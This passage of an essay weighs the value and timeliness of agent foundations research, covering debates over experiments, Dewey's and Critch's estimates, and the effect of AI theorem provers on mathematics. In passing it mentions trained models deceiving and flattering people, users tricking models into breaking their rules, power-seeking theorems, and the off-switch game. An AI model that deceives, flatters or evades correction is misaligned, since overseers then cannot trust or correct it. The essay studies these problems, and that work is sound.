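The page suggests that Demski might reject the third premise, while Soares and Yudkowsky would be more likely to reject the first. Demski also had a partial answer to the first, taken from computer security. To be confident in a system, engineers need an argument for its security that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, but they don't need an exact model of every attacker. This is a good standard, but most theorems in agent foundations don't yet meet it because their assumptions, such as unlimited time or a shared reflective oracle, are usually false of real systems.

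The page also objects that even a precise theory may be of little use for AI systthat nobody built from it, and developers train today's leading models without any theory of ideal agents. This objection may be the hardest to answer. MIRI's example of probability theory is a partial reply, since people use probability theory to analyze systems that do not follow it exactly. The theorem of Richens and colleagues about world models is another, because it applies to trained networks. But each such connection between a theory and real systems takes separate work to establish.

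Church, Turing and Post defined computation in different ways, and their definitions proved equivalent, which was an early sign that they had found something real. The signs for rationality are mixed. Many of the properties we want from logical reasoning follow from the logical induction criterion, which is encouraging, but carefully stated decision theories still recommend opposite actions in the same situation.

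Ngo coined the term "realism about rationality" in order to question the position, but now endorses something very close to it. In a comment on *Agent foundations*, Ngo says this and argues that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. The reversal is notable, but one person's change of mind is weak evidence.

### Theory without experiments

In *Agent foundations* (August 2025), Alex Altair finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to the work, and compares being asked about them to being asked for a soldered prototype. Altair thinks researchers already have enough information about agents but do not understand it, much as the axioms already settle a conjecture that nobody has proved. Chemistry needed experiments because everyday observations fit too many theories of matter. Altair's model for agent foundations is the theory of computation, which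 people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out without inventing the transistor.

Altair also wrote that Turing developed this theory to build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve Hilbert's decision problem. They are right. The correction weakens the analogy because Turing started from an exact problem, while Altair is still looking for the right concepts.

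The anonymous critic objected that there are agents to study now. People are agents in some respects, and anyone can run inexpensive tests on AI models that are agents to some degree. If a theory has no implications for either, there is little obvious reason to trust it about the first very powerful AI systems, which may be just as messy. Altair replied that checking a theory against reality comes later. After more than three years of work, Altair did not yet have a theory that made strong claims, but the whole purpose of the work was to apply one eventually.

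Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, which critics fault for studying energies that experiments can't reach, and asked for testable predictions about current AI systems. Cole Wyeth replied with the prediction that language models would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution without special training. Wyeth reported that this turned out to be true, and that Peter Bloem had found that models predict text better if they are first trained on a similar task. Wyeth called the connection "very loose", and people with other theories of language models might have made the same prediction. But it does show that at least some ideas of this kind can be tested.

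The critic quoted an older exchange about how to choose a historical example. A commenter called Villiam imagined two groups of early astronomers, one believing that planets move in perfect circles and the other that nature is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group is wrong, but the people who eventually discover how planets move will be its intellectual descendants. Ngo, who was still a skeptic, answered that the story works because it is about planets. Among sociologists studying what makes people happy, or investors studying which startups succeed, Ngo argued, the second group could make progress by trying things out, while the first might spend years on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

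Mateusz Bagiński thought that agency could turn out to resemble either computation or the complex systems that biologists study, and he considers it an open question which kind of theory agents need. In biology, for example, Kleiber's law holds that an animal's energy use grows roughly as the 3/4 power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy uses about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues were able to derive this law from the properties of the networks that carry resources around the body, such as blood vessels, because biologists had already measured the pattern.

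In an online dialogue, Alex_Altair and Elizabeth discuss chaos theory as another field that is hard to classify as mathematics or science, and consider studying how its shared methods formed. But chaos theory also drew on experiments. Edward Lorenz came across one of its central ideas in 1961, when a tiny rounding difference completely changed the output of a computer weather simulation.

In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, Fernand0 rejects the popular compromise that the field "needs empirical grounding" and holds that either a field of this kind can succeed without experiments or there is no such field. That choice looks too stark. Adam Shimi took a more flexible position in 2021, writing about alignment research in general. Shimi compared alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Scientists normally test theories and engineers improve designs by trial and error,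 but neither method gives its usual guarantees when the thing being studied doesn't exist yet. Shimi therefore recommended borrowing methods from many fields, especially theoretical computer science, whose researchers are good at learning from indirect evidence.

One way to show that a problem is hard is to show that an easier version is hard, just as someone who can't run 5 km can't run a marathon. Shimi applied this method to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once someone optimizes for it. Critics object that the law assumes people have fixed goals, when their values change. Shimi answers that changing goals are presumably harder to meet than fixed ones, so the difficulty should carry over.

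Another method is to rule out a type of argument. Nobody has settled whether P equals NP, but complexity theorists have proved that certain proof techniques cannot settle it. Shimi gives a similar role to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. If the thesis is true, nobody can conclude that an AI will be safe just because it is clever enough to understand what people want. These comparisons help explain the arguments, but they do not make them as secure as theorems. Nobody has proved that changing values are harder to satisfy than fixed ones, and Shimi accepts that this is open to debate.

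Shimi also draws on the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. It takes exponential time in the worst case but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by proving that a small random change to a hard input almost always makes the problem easy. Shimi compares this with theorems by Alex Turner and colleagues, which show that in certain environments most variants of any goal give an agent reasons to seek power. The goals that don't are like the hard inputs, because they are rare and a small change to one is likely to produce a goal that does.

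The history of the simplex algorithm is also a good argument against working without experiments. People had been running the algorithm for decades before Spielman and Teng explained its speed, and theorists learned from its success in practice that the worst case was a poor guide to how it usually performs. If theoretical computer science is the right model for agent foundations, then agent foundations needs working agents to observe as well as theorems about ideal ones.

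## Who uses the results, and whether they come in time

The fourth premise of the defense is that useful results from agent foundations would arrive in time and make AI safer. Agent foundations researchers expect a deadline, which Hilbert's school did not have. It also hardly mattered who eventually used the school's work, whereas agent foundations results have to reach the people who build or oversee AI systems.

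### How long the results from mathematics took

The table shows how long a few ideas from the programs in mathematics took to find an early use.

| Idea | Published | Early use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Whitehead's types | 1910 | Automath, a language for machine-checked proofs, 1967 | 57 |
| Church's lambda calculus | 1932 | The programming language LISP, 1960 | 28 |
| Turing's universal machine | 1936 | A theory for people who already had computers, 1950s | 14–23 |
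| Kreisel's outline for extracting a bound from a proof | 1952 | Kohlenbach's systematic method, 1990s | about 40 |
| Gödel's theorems | 1931 (announced 1930) | Bernays and von Neumann infer an error in Ackermann's consistency proof, January 1931 | less than 1 |

Most of these lags are longer than the time many people in AI safety expect to have. In 2023 MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence, or about 2032. By then logical induction will be 16 years old and the first paper on reflective oracles 17. People began using Turing's theory about that quickly, but the lambda calculus and types took longer. Even if artificial general intelligence arrives ten years later than estimated, an idea from 2016 that took as long as the lambda calculus to be used would be two years too late.

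The table is only a rough guide. It leaves out ideas nobody ever used, so it makes the typical wait look too short. But Church's idea couldn't be used in a programming language until computers existed, and LISP appeared only about a dozen years after the first modern ones started running. AI systems already exist, so an idea that engineers could apply to them would not face that delay.

Gödel's theorems were useful within months because they showed that a proof Hilbert's school was relying on must be wrong. An impossibility result can be useful without a machine or further theory, but only if someone is attempting what it rules out. The leading AI companies train neural networks and are not trying to build agents that act only on proofs, so the Löbian obstacle has not helped them avoid a similar mistake.

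### Why useful mathematics may not make AI safer

Reflective oracles gave game theorists a class of strategies they had sought for over twenty years. Engineers cannot use that class to find out whether a language model will deceive its users. To help with safety, a result has to improve some decision about a real system, and it should help people control AI more than it helps them build stronger AI.

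*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces a similar point from a reviewer of one of MIRI's papers on logical uncertainty. That paper guaranteed that a reasoner would eventually notice certain patterns. The reviewer thought this was more about the reasoner's strength than its safety, because a system that misses a pattern can still be perfectly safe if it knows how uncertain it is. For example, an AI that says it cannot tell whether a bridge will hold is less useful than one that can tell, but no more dangerous.

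Even a result with an obvious use needs someone willing to use it. *Theory and AI Alignment* describes a way to watermark text from language models, which Aaronson invented while on leave at OpenAI, before ChatGPT came out. A model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones. Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely. The method uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each option a number that looks random, and picks the word with the higher number. The text reads just as well, but someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and see that it uses the higher-numbered word nearly every time, whereas a person would use that word about half the time.

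OpenAI never deployed the method, partly because it worried that customers would dislike it and leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind uses a very similar method in Gemini but has given few people access to the detection tool. The idea went from theory to a widely used product within a few years, much faster than most of the ideas in the table, but most teachers who want to use it to catch cheating still can't.

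### Dewey's estimate

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, used twelve anonymous reviewers in its 2016 assessment of MIRI's papers. Four were its own technical advisers, seven were computer science professors, and one was a graduate student. Open Philanthropy concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work, though it called this "particularly tentative". But some reviewers found the work on reflection in HOL novel and impressive, and one was unexcited by MIRI's particular problems but "quite enthusiastic about the general space".

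In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, estimated how likely agent foundations was to help if it reached a high level of maturity and people had done relatively little other alignment research. Dewey gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI around the time advanced AI first became possible.

The number was low for two reasons. First, Dewey had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to design a real AI system or fix a problem in one. AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor were the obvious candidates, but the most Dewey had heard was that two accomplished machine learning researchers found AIXI inspiring. Second, few AI researchers supported the work, even among those who had thought carefully about the risks. Dewey knew that a lack of supporters can be misleading, since few professional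 philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory and Dewey still thought it was a significant step forward.

Dewey then lowered the estimate to about 10%, because other research might make agent foundations unnecessary. The main alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could learn rules of thumb that nobody knows how to formalize, and could ask people for help in unfamiliar situations. Dewey cited Christiano's argument that the system would not need a perfect understanding of human values, since even a vague one is enough to guess that people do not want it to kill them.

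Dewey still favored funding some of the work at a 10% chance. Other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a difference, and MIRI was ready to expand with more funding. But Dewey expected other safety research to draw more people into the field, and thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether its approach was more promising than it looked.

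### Soares's reply

In a comment on Dewey's assessment, Soares replied that developers can make many early mistakes that seem small but leave a system extremely hard to align. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, that decision is still a major source of security holes.

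MIRI studied logical uncertainty because every system that reasons about the physical world has to deal with it, and understanding such reasoning should help with many kinds of failure. Soares did not expect any particular theorem to prevent a particular disaster, but he hoped that a good theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way as probability theory.

In the 2016 comments, Soares also answered reviewers who doubted that problems with formal proof would matter for real AI. Soares agreed that advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, but argued that they would use shortcuts, and that a shortcut will probably fail if it approximates a method that would fail. This is a fair reason to study ideal cases, but it does not show which ideal method, if any, a neural network approximates.

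Soares traced the disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers to two questions: how hard it is to align AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how much basic research can influence which kind of powerful AI is built first. Events have supported the advisers on the second question. Companies built today's leading systems from neural networks, and in 2020 MIRI gave up its own attempt to find another way to build powerful AI.

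The first question is still open. Dewey's preferred alternative resembles how companies now train their models, but it has not solved the problem, which would have made agent foundations unnecessary. In 2026 researchers are still trying to stop trained models from deceiving and flattering people, and from helping users who trick the models into breaking their rules.

### Critch's ratings

In 2020 Critch, who had proved the theorem about FairBots with limited proof searches, rated ten areas of AI research by how much they could help prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Critch called the scores entirely subjective. They separate direct help from educational value, meaning how much someone learns about the problem by studying the area. A selection:

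| Area | Direct help | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) | 8/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 3/10 | 7/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 |

Critch rated agent foundations highest of the ten areas for educational value because he thought it did the best job of questioning assumptions that might be wrong. He scored it low on direct help because a better understanding of agents can also do harm. For instance, it might help advertisers manipulate people or help someone build a powerful decision-making system with bad goals. Critch therefore did not expect arbitrary contributions to help, but thought those aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful. He thought the best way to use the insights was to apply them elsewhere, for example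 to interpretability or to methods for combining many people's preferences.

Preference learning, which is close to the alternative Dewey favored, scored even lower than agent foundations for direct help. Two well-informed people could therefore rank similar areas in opposite orders, which is a good reason to treat both sets of numbers as rough.

Educational value is the kind most likely to arrive in time, because a researcher can benefit from an idea as soon as they understand it. It is also very hard to measure, though what teachers choose to teach is one indication. Roth's 2026 graduate course, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, covers voting theory, reliable probability forecasts, debates between AIs, and the "off-switch game", in which a machine decides whether to let a person turn it off. Its list of topics does not include Löb's theorem, logical induction or reflective oracles.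 One course is weak evidence, but it fits Dewey's observation that academics were much more interested in MIRI's work on AI that accepts correction than in its theories of ideal reasoning.

### When proofs are cheap

Since these assessments, AI systems have become better than people at proving many kinds of theorem. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

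These proofs are also cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release. The model solved 63% of them completely and special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it failed on most of them.

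AI could also shorten the time between an idea and its use. John McCarthy borrowed Church's notation for functions for LISP years after Church introduced it. A model trained on both logic and programming might make such a connection at once. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026).

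So far this speed has produced theorems but few applications. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that some uses would follow if people understood the ideas. The same progress also makes the deadline more pressing, since a system that can do years of mathematics in months is closer to the kind of AI that worried Soares and Fallenstein.

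### Whether the field lacks proofs or definitions

Proofs that take little effort to produce are most useful to people who already know what they want to prove. A problem could get onto djbinder's list only if mathematicians had already stated it and written about it, and much of agent foundations is not at that stage.

In the 2026 online discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, someone asked which alignment problems might suit mathematicians who fear AI will take their jobs. One commenter thought many problems in agent foundations are either too hard or poorly defined. Statements about what arbitrary programs can prove are often too hard, because programs are so varied. The commenter's example of a poorly defined problem was reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true.

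An agent needs this kind of reasoning to make decisions. Suppose a program will output 1. To check that this is the best choice, it has to work out what would happen if it output 0. But "this program outputs 0" is mathematically false, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a falsehood, including both that the program wins $100 and that it wins nothing. A theory has to pick the right answer, and the commenter thought philosophical progress was needed before anyone could even list the properties such a theory should have.

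Aaronson ran into the same difficulty in computer science. Complexity theorists have proved that a weak but trustworthy judge can force a powerful but untrustworthy machine to reveal whether certain mathematical statements are true. To apply these theorems to AI safety, someone would first have to turn "this AI will be nice" into a mathematical statement. Aaronson suggested that this step is about 90% of the problem. He described recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical, and after a few years in the field he had found no systematic answer to what theorists can contribute.

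The history of logical induction supports this view. An AI could probably have proved the theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues quickly, but only after someone had given it the criterion.

A question from Christiano shows how much work a definition can take. It concerns a neural network that takes 20 binary digits as input and produces 10 numbers, where an output of 10 negative numbers represents a catastrophe. If the network is random and each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, an input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of causing a catastrophe, so we should expect about 1,000 catastrophes across the roughly one million possible inputs. If there are none, that is an amazing coincidence unless the network's structure explains it. Christiano conjectured that, in such cases, there is always evidence that someone could check efficiently.

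Aaronson and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, could not settle the conjecture, but they worked out which networks it makes sense for. In many random networks with several layers, the output hardly depends on the input, so an absence of catastrophes would not be surprising. Aaronson and Dunbar proved that, in extremely wide networks, the outputs for different inputs become unrelated exactly when the function that each artificial neuron applies averages to zero on normally distributed inputs. One of the most common functions, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not average to zero, but subtracting a suitable constant corrects this. Researchers need results like this before they can usefully apply an AI theorem prover to the conjecture.

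There is less evidence about whether AI can supply definitions itself. The most encouraging example is OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture. According to the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, quoted by Aaronson, the proof uses a completely new kind of code, a mathematical object with a strange recursive construction. So AI can invent concepts that nobody gave it. But the conjecture determined what the code had to do, and a proof checker could confirm that it worked. Nobody has a comparable test for a definition of an aligned agent.

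Research on today's models also suggests that AI does best with a clear target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these behaviors partly because public benchmarks already measure them, and they contrast them with tasks where people cannot easily judge whether an answer is right.

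AI can produce new questions. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reported that Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems while they were writing a survey of mathematics for AI safety. The page count is little evidence of the problems' value. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can invent unlimited open problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of π, but very few teach us anything. He compares this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water.

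Cheap proofs could still help people find definitions by making it easier to prove that bad ones cannot work. Sawin and Demski, for example, proved this for one way of assigning starting probabilities. If each such test costs at most $1,000, a researcher could test 100 candidate definitions for $100,000. That is less than the $135,000 Resolution spent formalizing a single theorem, and Clark notes that its agents could closely follow the existing literature for that theorem. Someone would still have to decide what each definition should imply, and a failed attempt at a proof would often leave it unclear whether the definition works.

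People also need time to understand what a machine has proved. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50% more productive at mathematics with AI, even though it often does hours of work in minutes. This is about what we would expect if AI eliminated a third of the work and left the rest unchanged. Similarly, when Demski worked with Claude on trust between people and AI, Claude wrote Lean proofs faster than Demski could read them.
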